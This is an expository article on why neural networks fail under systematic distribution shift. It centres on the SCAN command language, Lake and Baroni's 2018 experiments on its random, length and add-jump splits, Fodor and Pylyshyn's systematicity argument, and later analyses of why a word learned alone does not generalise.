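# Why neural networks fail under systematic distribution shift, and how the SCAN experiments framed the problem

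## Systematic distribution shift and the SCAN commands

Systematic distribution shift occurs when the inputs a machine-learning model trains on differ in a regular way from those it must later handle, while the rule linking input to output stays the same. Neural networks can fail badly under this shift. A network may turn "run twice", "walk twice" and thousands of other commands into the right actions, respond correctly to "jump", and still get "jump twice" wrong.

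The best-known test of this failure is SCAN, a miniature language of movement commands that Lake and Baroni (2018) introduced in *Generalization without Systematicity*. They divided the commands into training and test sets in several ways, called splits. The networks' accuracy was close to perfect on some splits and close to zero on others, and researchers have debated why ever since.

### Training, testing and shift

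To train a network, an engineer supplies many pairs of an input x and its correct output y, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to bring the network's outputs closer to the correct ones. The engineer then measures performance on a test set of pairs not used in training. For decades, engineers usually shuffled the available data and split it at random into training and test sets. Scores on these tests rose very fast. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than 400 papers on language processing, gives the example of GLUE, a popular suite of language tests. Scores on GLUE were between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 and passed 90 within a year.

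When a dataset is split at random, it is reasonable to assume that the training and test sets are samples from one probability distribution. A high test score is then good evidence of how a model will do on further samples from that distribution, but much weaker evidence of how it will do on inputs from anywhere else. Hupkes and colleagues list many studies in which models with excellent scores on random splits did poorly once the test data differed from the training data in some specific way.

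The difference has a standard formal description. A distribution over pairs factors into two pieces:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

In a covariate shift, the probability of meeting a given input, p(x), changes between training and testing, while the probability of an output given that input, p(y | x), stays the same. Systematic shift, as SCAN tests it, is a covariate shift in which the change can be stated as a rule, such as "no training command combines 'jump' with another word". The test inputs also lie outside the support of the training distribution, the set of inputs that have non-zero probability in training.

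Falling outside the support matters because it disables the textbook remedy, importance weighting. Write P(x) for the training distribution and Q(x) for the test distribution. Suppose that nine in ten training commands concern walking and one in ten concerns running, while the test set has equal shares of each. Importance weighting multiplies the model's error on each training example by w(x) = Q(x) / P(x), which comes to 5 for the running commands and 5/9 for the walking ones. If L(x) measures how wrong the model is on x, then the weighted training error is

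Σ P(x) · w(x) · L(x) = Σ Q(x) · L(x)

and the right-hand side is the average error on the test distribution. Training on the reweighted data therefore amounts to training for the test.

Importance weighting works only where the training probability P(x) is above zero. For an input that never appears in training, the ratio is undefined and there is no example to weight. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* that weighted training error equals test error for every model if the training support covers the test support. If some test inputs fall outside the training support, weighted training error is strictly smaller than test error because the sum omits those inputs. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) gives the medical example of a sample with no women, which no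 choice of weights can correct for.

The shift is even more severe in the systematic SCAN splits, where no command appears in both the training and test sets. Q(x) is therefore zero for every training command, which makes every weight zero. The weighted error is then zero however well or badly the model performs.

What a model does outside the support of its training data depends on its inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer one function over others that fit the training data equally well. Fang and colleagues show this with four coloured squares in a two-by-two grid. The training data come only from the left-hand squares, red on top and blue below, and the test covers all four. If the right-hand squares have the same colours as their neighbours, a classifier that extends its dividing line straight across gets everything right. If the right-hand colours are swapped, the same trained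 classifier is right half the time, which is no better than guessing.

The squares also show a weakness in the definition. Outside the training support, the condition that p(y | x) "stays the same" cannot be checked against the training data. It means something only if a rule fixes the right answer for inputs that never occurred in training. People can dispute what that rule is for natural data, but Lake and Baroni avoided the dispute by writing the rule down.

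### The SCAN commands

SCAN stands for "Simplified version of the CommAI Navigation tasks", which were an earlier set of exercises for learning agents. The learner must translate a command in simplified English into the corresponding sequence of actions. The commands use 13 words: "walk", "look", "run", "jump", "turn", "left", "right", "opposite", "around", "twice", "thrice", "and", "after". The six actions are WALK, LOOK, RUN, JUMP, LTURN (turn left) and RTURN (turn right).

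A phrase-structure grammar, which is a set of rules for building phrases out of smaller phrases, generates every command. Lake and Baroni print it in full, and it is small enough to count through by hand:

- The four movement words can stand alone. Each can also take "left" or "right", which gives eight directed phrases such as "jump left", and "turn left" and "turn right" bring these to ten.
- "Opposite" or "around" can go between the two words of any directed phrase ("jump opposite left", "turn around right"). That adds twenty, for 34 phrases in all.
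- Each of the 34 can stand as it is or take "twice" or "thrice", which makes 102.
- A full command is one of the 102, or two of them with "and" or "after" in between: 102 + 2 × 102 × 102 = 20,910.

No phrase in the grammar can contain another phrase of its own kind, so the language is finite. The longest commands have nine words, and the longest action sequences have 48 steps.

Interpretation functions then assign each command exactly one action sequence. In the table, ⟦u⟧ stands for the actions that belong to the phrase u.

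| Phrase | Actions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| u left | LTURN ⟦u⟧ | "jump left": LTURN JUMP |
| u opposite left | LTURN LTURN ⟦u⟧ | "run opposite left": LTURN LTURN RUN |
| u around left | LTURN ⟦u⟧, four times over | "look around left": LTURN LOOK LTURN LOOK LTURN LOOK LTURN LOOK |
| x twice | ⟦x⟧ ⟦x⟧ | "walk twice": WALK WALK |
| x thrice | ⟦x⟧ ⟦x⟧ ⟦x⟧ | "jump thrice": JUMP JUMP JUMP |
| x and z | ⟦x⟧ ⟦z⟧ | "run and look": RUN LOOK |
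| x after z | ⟦z⟧ ⟦x⟧ | "run after look": LOOK RUN |

The functions for "right" are the same, with RTURN in place of LTURN. "Turn" adds no action of its own, so "turn left" produces one LTURN and "turn around left" produces four.

Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018), in *Jump to better conclusions*, use the command "jump opposite left after walk twice" as an example, and it exercises most of the machinery. The word "after" joins two phrases and reverses their order, so the actions for "walk twice" come first. "Twice" repeats the actions of "walk", which gives WALK WALK. "Jump opposite left" is two left turns and then the action of "jump", which gives LTURN LTURN JUMP. Putting the pieces together yields

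WALK WALK LTURN LTURN JUMP

The word "jump" matters at only one point in this derivation, where the learner needs to know that it means JUMP. Replacing it with "run" changes one symbol of the output. A learner who knows the rules for "after", "twice" and "opposite left" from other verbs, and knows what "jump" means alone, knows enough to interpret the command.

### What separates the splits

A random split of SCAN also tests the model on commands it has not seen in training, because each command occurs only once in the dataset. Lake and Baroni put 80% of the commands in the training set and 20% in the test set. One test command is "jump opposite right after walk around right thrice". Each half of it occurs 83 times in the training set, but only in other commands.

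A split is not systematic just because its test commands are absent from training. Any sample misses part of the support of the distribution it was drawn from. In SCAN's random split, every command has the same four-in-five chance of landing in training, so chance alone determines which commands are held out, and no regularity separates them from the rest.

In the add-jump split, a rule determines which commands are in training and which are in the test. Training includes "jump" only as a one-word command, together with every command that does not contain the word. The test consists of the other 7,706 commands that contain "jump", so "jump twice" never appears in training. The length split instead divides commands by the number of actions they need. Training takes the 16,990 commands that need at most 22 actions, and the test takes the remaining 3,920, which need between 24 and 48. Later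 splits, beginning with *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), withhold combinations of words even though training includes each word in longer commands.

Both of the original systematic splits keep every word and every construction in the training data but reduce coverage, meaning how fully the training data show each part in the positions and contexts that the test will use. Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of parts that training supplied in other combinations. Duneau (2025), in *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models*, gives a strict definition, under which a model generalises compositionally if being correct on the training set ensures being correct on everything the grammar can build from the parts in that set. For the add-jump split, this covers all of SCAN, since "jump" itself is among the training parts. A model that scored 95%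 on the test commands would have learned a great deal but would not meet this standard.

Whether a split counts as a shift depends partly on how one describes the data. The add-jump training and test commands are disjoint as strings of words, but Lake and Baroni remark that the two sets look quite similar in terms of abstract rules, because the test applies the same few operations to one more verb. A learner that represented commands by those rules would hardly face a shift. The experiments in effect test whether networks learn to represent commands that way without being told to.

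### The models and their score

The networks in these experiments are sequence-to-sequence models: they read one sequence and write another, one symbol at a time. Such a model computes the probability of a whole output as a product over its steps,

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | y₁, x) · p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) · …

where each factor is the probability of the next symbol given the command and the symbols already written. One of the possible symbols marks the end of the sequence. For "jump opposite left after walk twice" the correct output therefore takes six steps, the five actions and then the end symbol. Stopping is a prediction like any other, and a model can get it wrong, which becomes important for long outputs. At test time the model's own earlier outputs go back in as context, so a mistake at one step also affects the steps after it.

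Lake and Baroni used recurrent networks. A recurrent network processes one word at a time, using each word to update a list of numbers called its hidden state. One such network, the encoder, processes the command, and its final state becomes the starting state of a second network, the decoder, which outputs the actions. Two common variants, the long short-term memory network (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU), add gates that control how much of the old state each update keeps, which helps them carry information over longer sequences.

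In the plain design, the decoder works from a single summary of the entire command. Attention removes that bottleneck. At each output step, the model computes a weight for every input word, with the weights adding up to one, and passes the weighted average of the encoder's states to the decoder. A step that should produce JUMP can then draw mostly on the state for the word "jump". Transformers drop the recurrent connections and use attention to relate all positions in a sequence to one another. The most successful language models were already Transformers by the time of Baroni's *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019). Because architecture might matter for systematic shift, Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019), in *Compositionality decomposed*, ran the same tests on a recurrent model, a Transformer and a convolutional model, which processes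 a sequence through sliding windows of fixed width. They tested the recombination of known parts separately from length generalisation, which is correct performance on sequences longer than any in training.

SCAN is usually scored by exact-match accuracy, the share of test commands for which the model's entire output is correct. A single wrong or extra action makes the whole output count as wrong, which penalizes errors heavily on long outputs. If a model were right 99% of the time at each step, independently of the other steps, it would get the six-step example right about 94% of the time and a command with 48 actions only about 62% of the time. A low score on long commands can therefore come from an accumulation of small errors as well as from a missing rule, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

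### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

The question behind SCAN predates it by thirty years. In the 1980s, researchers known as connectionists proposed networks of simple interconnected units as models of the human mind. The older view, which its defenders called Classical, held that thinking consists of operations on structured symbols, much as in a conventional computer. In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn replied to the connectionists in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, resting much of their case on a property they named systematicity.

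Fodor and Pylyshyn start from the claim that the ability to understand some sentences is intrinsically connected to the ability to understand certain others. Nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John". A traveller who has memorised an enormous phrase book could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, because one can learn any entry without learning the rest. Native speakers never have gaps like that in their own language. Fodor and Pylyshyn grant that learning vocabulary does resemble learning a phrase book, since knowing "cat" doesn't help with "deciduous conifer".

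Sentences are systematic because they have parts. If "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases, and English allows a noun phrase, a transitive verb and another noun phrase in that order, then a speaker who knows the pattern can put either phrase in either position. Fodor and Pylyshyn apply the same reasoning to thought. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can think that the girl loves John, so the two mental representations must consist of the same parts in different arrangements. On their account, connectionist networks have units and connections but no representations with such parts. A connectionist could build a symbol system out of units, but then the explanation for systematicity would be the symbol system, and the network would only implement it.

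The argument does not depend on there being infinitely many sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn chose it partly because connectionists had rejected the idealisation that speakers have unbounded abilities. It therefore applies unchanged to a finite language like SCAN, with "run twice" and "jump twice" replacing the sentences about John and the girl.

Fodor and Pylyshyn also go further than predicting that networks will make mistakes. They insist that the absence of gaps in human abilities is no accident. A network that happened to handle both sentences after enough training would not satisfy them, because nothing in its design would explain why one ability comes with the other.

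Connectionists replied quickly. In *Why Fodor and Pylyshyn Were Wrong*, Chalmers (1990) argues that Fodor and Pylyshyn's reasoning, if sound, would also show that networks implementing a symbol system cannot combine meanings from parts, because none of its steps exempts them. Everyone in the debate, including Fodor and Pylyshyn, agrees that such networks can. Chalmers thinks the mistake is to extend a conclusion about localist networks, where one unit stands for one concept, to distributed networks, where a concept is a pattern across many units and the pattern can have internal structure.

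He supported this with an experiment. One network learned to compress 125 active sentences, such as "John loves Michael", and their 125 passive counterparts into patterns over 13 units. A separate network then learned to turn the pattern for an active sentence into the pattern for its passive, without decoding the sentence into words. After training on 75 pairs, it transformed all 50 remaining active sentences correctly.

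Chalmers's experiment is hard to fault as a reply to the claim that distributed patterns cannot support structure-sensitive operations, but it is weaker as evidence of systematicity. He picked the training sentences at random, with five possible fillers for each position, so each name almost certainly appeared in training as both subject and object. The compressing network had also trained on all 250 sentences, including those in the test. In SCAN's terms, this is a small random split. He did not try the harder case, where a name appears in only one position during training and the network must then handle it in another.

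Other replies had similar trouble. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists half a dozen recent network models that their designers or others had offered as answers to the challenge, and finds it generally unclear whether they were. A later paper, *Systematicity*, compared network simulations with new data from human subjects. Feedforward and simple recurrent networks both generalised less than the subjects did, but tensor networks, whose design supports relations between items, overcame this limitation. Lake and Baroni describe the results up to 2018 as mixed, and they knew of no earlier tests of systematicity in modern sequence-to-sequence models.

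## What Lake and Baroni tested in 2018 and what they concluded

When Lake and Baroni ran their experiments, recurrent sequence-to-sequence networks dominated machine translation. Most sentences a translation system is given have never occurred before, so these networks could evidently generalise in some way. Lake and Baroni wanted to know whether the networks would still generalise when the test commands differed systematically from the training commands.

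### The search over 180 networks

Lake and Baroni tested many recurrent networks, because if one failed, a different size or training setting might have done better. They used the LSTM, the GRU and the older simple recurrent network, which has no gates. They built each kind with and without attention, with one or two layers, and with 25, 50, 100, 200 or 400 units per layer. They also tried three levels of dropout, which switches off a random share of the units during training so that the network doesn't depend on any single one. This gave 180 architectures. They trained each one five times on each of four SCAN splits, starting from different random weights each time, and only 23 of the 3,600 runs failed to finish.

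Lake and Baroni trained each network for 100,000 steps. At each step, the network saw one command with its correct actions, and its weights were then updated. The commands were drawn at random from a much smaller set, so the network saw the same ones repeatedly. Half the time, the decoder received the correct previous action as its next input. Otherwise it received its own previous output, as it did at test time.

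For each split, Lake and Baroni report the score of the architecture that did best on that split and the score of the architecture that did best overall, a two-layer LSTM with 200 units per layer, dropout of 0.5 and no attention. Each figure below is the mean exact-match accuracy of five runs.

| Test | Best network on this test | Overall best network |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 99.8% | 99.7% |
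| Length split | 20.8% | 13.8% |
| Length split, correct output length forced | 60.2% | 23.6% |
| "Turn left" trained only as a one-phrase command | 90.3% | 90.0% |
| "Jump" trained only as a one-word command | 1.2% | 0.08% |

The 20.8% and the 1.2% are each the highest of 180 scores, so if anything they overstate how well the networks did. The networks did learn their training commands. The overall best network got more than 99.5% of the training commands right in each of the main experiments, and the best network on each test got at least 95% right.

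### Recombining familiar phrases

On the random split, the best LSTMs made almost no mistakes. Simple recurrent networks without attention stayed below 1.5% accuracy and did just as badly on the training commands, so they had not learned the task at all. With attention, they averaged 59.7%, and individual architectures ranged from 18.4% to 94.0%. LSTMs and GRUs did well without attention, and Lake and Baroni suspect that commands of at most nine words are too short for it to matter much in gated networks.

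Because 80% of all commands is a large training set, Lake and Baroni also trained the overall best network on much smaller random samples, always with 100,000 training presentations. With 1% of the commands (about 210), it got about 5% of new commands right. With 2% it got about 54% right, and with 4% about 93%.

All but 102 of SCAN's 20,910 commands consist of two simple phrases joined by "and" or "after", and there are 102 simple phrases to choose from. A 1% sample of 210 commands therefore contains about 420 phrases, or roughly four copies of each. Lake and Baroni likewise found that the simple phrases in the test commands occurred four times on average in the 1% sample, and that only one was missing from it. In the 2% sample none was missing and the average was eight. The network that got 5% right had been trained on practically every phrase it needed, and on each training command nearly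 500 times, but each phrase appeared in too few different commands. Accuracy passed 90% when the average phrase appeared in about sixteen.

Lake and Baroni call the result on the random split an important positive one because it shows, under controlled conditions, that sequence-to-sequence networks can handle thousands of new inputs after relatively few examples. They also think this test is undemanding, because a network can succeed by what they call "mix-and-match", putting familiar pieces into familiar templates.

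### Longer action sequences

The length split requires more than that. Baroni's lecture slides, *Compositional generalization in artificial neural networks and humans*, show how small the step from training to test can be. "Jump around left twice" takes 16 actions and "walk opposite right twice" takes six, so the two joined by "and" take 22, and the command is in the training set. Changing the last word to "thrice" adds three actions, which puts the new command in the test set at 25. A system that translates the parts correctly should handle both commands equally well.

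No network performed well. The best was a GRU with attention and 50 units, far smaller than the best network on the random split. Nearly all the successes were on the shortest test outputs, and accuracy dropped sharply between 25 and 26 actions. Lake and Baroni concede that people might not manage very long sequences either, but they find a drop at that point striking. They also sorted the results by the number of words in the command. The network that performed best overall succeeded only on some commands of eight or nine words, and in training every output of 20 or more actions came from a command of that length. They conclude that the network generalised only to the cases most like its training examples.

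Lake and Baroni also checked whether the decoder's search caused the errors. The decoder picked the most probable action at each step, which can miss a sequence that is more probable as a whole. They compared the probability the network gave its own output with the probability it gave the correct one. In almost every error, the network gave its wrong output the higher probability. On average, fewer than one test command per run, out of thousands, failed because of the search.

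Lake and Baroni also checked whether the networks failed only because they stopped too soon. They forced each output to the correct length by ignoring any end symbol that came too early and taking the next most probable action instead. Even with this unrealistic help, the overall best network's accuracy rose only from 13.8% to 23.6%. The GRU's accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%, but it still did much worse on longer outputs, falling from 95.76% at 24 actions to 22.8% at 48.

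Lake and Baroni do not discuss one possible explanation for the drop at 26 actions. "Walk around left" takes eight actions, so "walk around left thrice" takes 24, and the length split excludes every command containing that phrase from training. The same is true of the corresponding phrases for the other movement verbs and for "right", so eight phrases are missing in all. A count based on the grammar shows that 3,144 of the 3,920 test commands contain at least one of them, including 8 of the 336 commands with 24 actions, 192 of the 448 with 25, and all 512 with 26. The 776 test commands without a missing phrase all have eight or nine words, which fits the other pattern that Lake and Baroni noticed.

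Much of the length split therefore also tests a new combination, "around" with "thrice" for a movement verb, so a low score on it cannot be attributed to length alone. The missing phrases don't fully explain the low scores either. When the GRU was forced to produce output of the correct length, it scored 60.2%, which is possible only if it got at least half of the commands with a missing phrase right. Much of that network's trouble therefore came from ending its output at the wrong point.

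### "Turn left" and "jump"

The next experiment is the closest to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument, and to the thought experiment that opens Lake and Baroni's paper, in which a person who learns an invented verb, "to dax", immediately understands "dax twice". Lake and Baroni ran the experiment once with "turn left" as the new command and once with "jump". They didn't test the other verbs because "walk", "run" and "look" occur in exactly the same kinds of command as "jump". They gave the new command about 10% of all training presentations so that the networks would learn it well. Without this extra exposure, the results were consistently worse.

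Accuracy was about 90% for "turn left" but almost zero for "jump". In its median run, the overall best network got only two of the 7,706 composed "jump" commands right: "jump and run opposite right" and "jump and walk around left thrice". Both begin with a plain JUMP and continue with something familiar. Yet, as Baroni points out, the network got "jump and run" wrong.

Lake and Baroni attribute the difference to the training outputs. When the command "turn left" appears only by itself in training, the action LTURN still appears in many outputs, because commands such as "walk left and jump left" require LTURN WALK LTURN JUMP. The network therefore gets direct evidence of how LTURN combines with other actions. In the "jump" experiment, the action JUMP appears in the output of only one training command.

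This is plausible, but the two tests also differ in other ways. The words "turn" and "left" appear in many other training commands, such as "turn right twice" and "walk left", so training covers the input words better as well. The "turn left" test is also narrower. It has 1,208 commands, according to the split sizes that the software library TensorFlow lists. Because "turn opposite left" and "turn around left" stay in training, the only new phrases are "turn left twice" and "turn left thrice". The other new commands join "turn left" to another phrase with "and" or "after". In the other test, "jump" appears in 20 new phrases. Comparing 90% with 1% therefore does not isolate the effect of having seen the action in other outputs.

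Even in the successful "turn left" test, the errors followed an odd pattern. In the median run, the overall best network made 45 errors, all on conjunctions in which one half was "turn left" (22 cases) or "turn left thrice" (23 cases), rather than at random or on the longest commands. The network executed both phrases correctly on their own. It also got "turn left thrice and turn left" right, and "jump right and turn left twice", but not "jump right and turn left". A person who understands the longer command could hardly fail on the shorter one. Lake and Baroni conclude that a network can score almost perfectly without working the way a rule-user would.

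To see how the network represented "jump", Lake and Baroni looked at the encoder's final state for each command, which is all that the decoder receives in a network without attention. They compared these states by their cosine,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

which is 1 when two states point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. For several commands they then listed the training commands with the most similar states.

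| Command | Closest training commands, with cosine |
|---|---|
| "run" | "look" 0.73; "walk" 0.65; "walk after run" 0.55 |
| "jump" | "run" 0.15; "walk" 0.13; "turn right" 0.12 |
| "run twice" | "look twice" 0.72; "run twice and look opposite right thrice" 0.65; "run twice and run right twice" 0.64 |
| "jump twice" | "walk and walk" 0.19; "run and walk" 0.16; "walk opposite right and walk" 0.12 |

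The network's representation of "run" is close to those of the other verbs, while its representation of "jump" is close to nothing. Lake and Baroni interpreted this to mean that the network never linked "jump" to the other basic commands, and so had no basis for applying "twice" to it as it did to them. The word itself doesn't explain the isolation, since "jump" had the same kind of neighbours as "run" after training on the random split. The cosine similarities fit Lake and Baroni's account well, but they don't prove that the isolation caused the errors.

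A person knows that jumping is the same sort of thing as walking, but a network that has met "jump" only by itself has no evidence of it. Lake and Baroni grant that this arguably makes the setup too opaque for a computational model, so they added a few composed "jump" commands to the training set. They used the network that had done best on "jump" and again gave the new word 10% of the presentations. The network got 38.3% of the remaining composed commands right after training with 8 of them, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. *Still Not Systematic After All These Years* (Lake and Baroni, 2017), an earlier version of the paper, used the overall best network instead, which got 4.1% right with 4 composed commands, 15.3% with 8, 70.2% with 16 and 89.9% with 32.

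Thirty-two commands are a tiny part of the more than 7,700 that contain "jump", so in one sense the network learned quickly. But Lake and Baroni stress that it improved gradually. Someone who knows the rules needs only to find out that "jump" is a verb like the others, and should then get everything right at once. Lake and Baroni take the gradual improvement as a sign that lack of evidence about "jump" was not the only obstacle, and that the networks generalise strongly but not in the all-or-nothing way that rules would produce.

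### A new word in French translation

To check whether the networks' failures were peculiar to SCAN, an artificial language, Lake and Baroni trained an LSTM with attention to translate short English sentences into French. They used 10,000 sentence pairs for training and 1,180 for testing. No sentence was longer than nine words, and the English ones all began with phrases such as "I am" or "they are". The network scored 28.6 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures the overlap between a machine's translation and a human one.

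They then trained a fresh network on the same pairs plus 1,000 copies of "I am daxy", with the translation "je suis daxiste". The score on the original test set fell by less than a point. They tested the new word in eight sentences: "you are daxy", "he is daxy", "I am not daxy", "you are not daxy", "he is not daxy", "I am very daxy", "you are very daxy" and "he is very daxy". The network translated only "he is daxy" correctly. The result was the same with 100 copies, and with 10 copies or one the network got none right.

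The sentence patterns themselves were not too hard. They had appeared in training with an average of 22 different predicates each, and the network got all eight sentences right when "tired" replaced "daxy", although only one of those eight had been in its training data. "Tired" had appeared in 80 different constructions. As with "run" and "jump" in SCAN, the network could use a word in new contexts after training on it in many contexts, but not after training on it in only one, however often it appeared. The test was small, with one invented word in eight sentences, and Lake and Baroni offer it only as a proof of concept.

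### From low scores to missing rules

Lake and Baroni conclude from these results that models of the time cannot extract systematic rules from training data. They use "rule" to mean an instruction with variables. In SCAN, for example, "x twice" means performing the actions for x two times, whatever phrase x is. A learner that has this rule and knows the meaning of "jump" can produce the actions for "jump twice" without further training.

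Lake and Baroni anticipate the objection that their results could be read as "a trivial confirmation of the basic principle of statistical machine learning" that training and test data should come from the same distribution. On this reading, the network's failure is unsurprising because there was never any guarantee that it would work on inputs unlike those it trained on.

Lake and Baroni argue that people can generalise to data unlike any they have met, provided that the data follow rules they already know, so the principle that learners generalise only to data like their training data cannot fully explain learning. They add that the training data in both systematic splits contain enough evidence for the rules. The length split keeps examples of every modifier and connective that the test needs, and the "jump" split shows them in many combinations with the other primitive commands. A learner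 that used those rules would face hardly any shift.

Lake and Baroni wrote in 2018 that they suspected humans would have no problem with the "jump" test, but they had not run an experiment to check. Lake, Linzen and Baroni did so in *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions* (2019). They invented a small language of nonsense words whose meanings were rows of coloured circles, so that participants could not rely on English. Four words stood for single colours. Three worked as functions: one tripled the colour before it, one arranged two colours in alternation, and one reversed the order of what stood on either side of it. As in SCAN, one colour word appeared only by itself during the study phase but was part of every test instruction.

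People who saw two examples of each function got 84.3% of new instructions right, and 76.0% of those that required combining functions. No recurrent network trained on the same 14 study instructions passed 2.5%, and these networks included the overall best architecture from the 2018 paper. The examples stayed on the screen, so participants did not have to remember them. The human figures also leave out participants who failed the attention checks or did not master the study items. With no exclusions, overall accuracy was 72.0%, still far above the networks'.

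The same study complicates the other half of the reply, because people brought assumptions to the task that the examples had not taught them. In about a quarter of their errors, they treated every word as standing for exactly one circle. In a second experiment, participants learned only that one nonsense word meant red, then had to guess the meaning of another by choosing from red and blue circles. Of 22 participants, 18 answered with a single blue circle, although nothing in the example ruled out red. The same evidence may be enough for a learner with such an inductive bias but not for one without it. Baroni later wrote that a learner who meets "jump" only in isolation could reasonably conclude that it behaves differently from the other verbs and decline to extend it. The "jump" result therefore shows a difference between people and these networks, but it is weaker evidence that the networks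 overlooked something the training commands had established.

Lake and Baroni consider the objection that neural networks may be poor models of the mind, but that this matters little if they translate well. They answer that systematicity is an extremely efficient way to generalise, since a person who encounters the word "daxy" once can use it in unlimited sentences, and that its absence may help to explain why neural networks need so much training data. They first called lack of systematicity "an important factor" behind the need for very large training sets, but softened this in the published abstract to "might be partially responsible". The softer wording is better, because their only evidence from outside SCAN is the word "daxy".

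### The questions that later researchers took over

*Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) traces the systematic evaluation of compositional generalisation in neural networks to SCAN. SCAN's two hard splits gave researchers separate problems to work on, using a word learned alone and producing longer outputs. A few months later, in *Rearranging the Familiar*, Baroni, Lake and João Loula added the problem of combining familiar words in new ways. Researchers still use the original splits. *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (2026) uses the split with a word learned alone to check a replication, and *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports that Transformers trained directly on SCAN solve the random split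 but fail on longer sequences and new templates.

Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, place the splits on a scale that Hadley proposed in 1994. Weak systematicity means handling new combinations of words that all appeared in the same syntactic positions in training, and Vegner and colleagues suspect that the random split tests no more than that. Strong systematicity means handling words in positions they never occupied in training, which the "jump" test is meant to measure. The length split falls between the two and requires at least what Hadley called quasi-systematicity, the ability to handle familiar words inside embedded clauses.

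Lake and Baroni also suggested ways to fix these failures. The first was to train a network on many small problems with similar rules, so that it could do well on all of them only by finding the rules. The second was to build in either separate functions for individual words, which the network would learn to combine, or a memory that stores variables apart from the rest of the computation. They warned against tricks that would solve only SCAN, such as a special mechanism for copying or a clever choice of starting values for new words. Researchers have since pursued versions of the first two ideas, and have also had to work out how to tell whether a network that passes SCAN has learned the rules or found a shortcut. Bastings and colleagues raised this problem within months, when they argued that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation.

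It is no simpler to infer from a network's failure that it lacks rules. Fodor and Pylyshyn had made a claim about the form of mental representations, but Lake and Baroni mostly measured behaviour, and examined internal representations only in their table of cosines. Vegner and colleagues argue that a lot of later work blurred the distinction between representations and behaviour. A network might represent commands systematically and still fail to use that representation because another component interferes before the output.

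The 2018 paper also set the standard of success. If the question is whether a network has the rules, 88.4% is a failure, because a learner that has the rule for "twice" applies it to every verb. Baroni applied the same standard when a convolutional network later reached 69.2% on the "jump" split. That was far above the recurrent networks' scores, but he took it as evidence that the network had not extracted the correct rules, since a network that had would have made no errors.

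## Why a word learned alone does not enter new commands

Lake and Baroni attributed the near-zero scores on the add-jump split to the network representing "jump" separately from the other verbs. Much of this separation comes from the training procedure, and later researchers changed the data and the architecture to see what would remove it.

### What training does to "jump"

The first layer of a network replaces each word with a list of numbers, called its embedding, and all later layers work on those numbers. Embeddings start out random. At each training step the algorithm computes the gradient of the loss, the direction in which small changes to the numbers would raise the error fastest, and moves the numbers the opposite way.

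A word's embedding affects the output only for commands that contain the word, so only those commands contribute to its gradient. The add-jump split has 13,204 distinct training commands. By a count based on the grammar, "run" occurs in 5,943 of them, while "jump" occurs in one. The embedding of "jump" therefore depends on the loss for a single command:

L("jump") = −log p(JUMP | "jump") − log p(end | "jump", JUMP)

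The training loss on the command "jump" has two terms, one that is small when the network gives JUMP a high probability and one that is small when it then gives stopping a high probability. Any embedding of "jump" that leads to both gives a low loss, whether or not it is close to the embedding of "run". Once both probabilities are near 1, the gradient is near zero and the embedding barely changes. Extra copies of the command don't help, because each one pulls the embedding in the same direction.

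Unlike "jump", the verbs "walk", "run" and "look" all occur in the same kinds of command, and "run twice" differs from "walk twice" only in which action the network must repeat. The simplest way to fit thousands of such commands is to give the three verbs similar embeddings and process "twice" the same way after each. The weights that process "twice" therefore learn to work on embeddings from one region. The embedding of "jump" lies outside that region, so nothing in the training data determines what those weights do with "jump twice".

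The output side makes matters worse. At each step the network gives every action a score z, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities p. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score of action k is

∂L/∂z = p − 1 if k is the correct action, and p if it is not

Since p is positive, each training step lowers the score of every wrong action. JUMP is a wrong action at every step of the other 13,203 commands, so the network is trained thousands of times not to produce JUMP when the command contains "twice" or "left". Russin, Jo and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics*, call the failure "quite natural" from a statistical point of view, since "jump" never occurs with an adverb in training.

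The decoder could also go wrong because it receives its own previous action as input. In training, only the end symbol ever follows JUMP, so the decoder may learn to stop after it. When Bastings and colleagues removed this input from a GRU with attention, accuracy rose from 59.1% to 90.8% on the "turn left" test but fell from 12.5% to 0.7% on the add-jump split, so the link from JUMP to stopping can't be the main problem.

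*CTL++* (2022) shows a similar isolation in a smaller task, where networks learn to apply functions to eight symbols. It compares runs that generalised to new combinations of functions with runs that did not. In a failed run, the network had formed two separate representations of the same symbol, and it did not have to apply functions trained on one representation to the other until the test. The successful runs showed no such division.

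### More verbs in the same amount of data

If the network can't use "jump" in new commands because so little connects it to the other verbs, then changing the other verbs should affect how it handles "jump", even if it still sees "jump" only once. Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models* by adding invented verbs to SCAN, such as "swim" and "clap", which follow the same grammar as "walk" and have their own actions. They call a verb that also appears in longer training commands an example primitive. The original split has three. As they added more, they removed other commands so that the training set never exceeded its original size, and they kept the test set the same.

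Accuracy rose with the number of example primitives for both LSTMs and Transformers, and the Transformers became almost perfect. With 100 example primitives, the networks did far better with "jump", even though each verb had only about 130 commands of its own, compared with nearly 6,000 in the original split.

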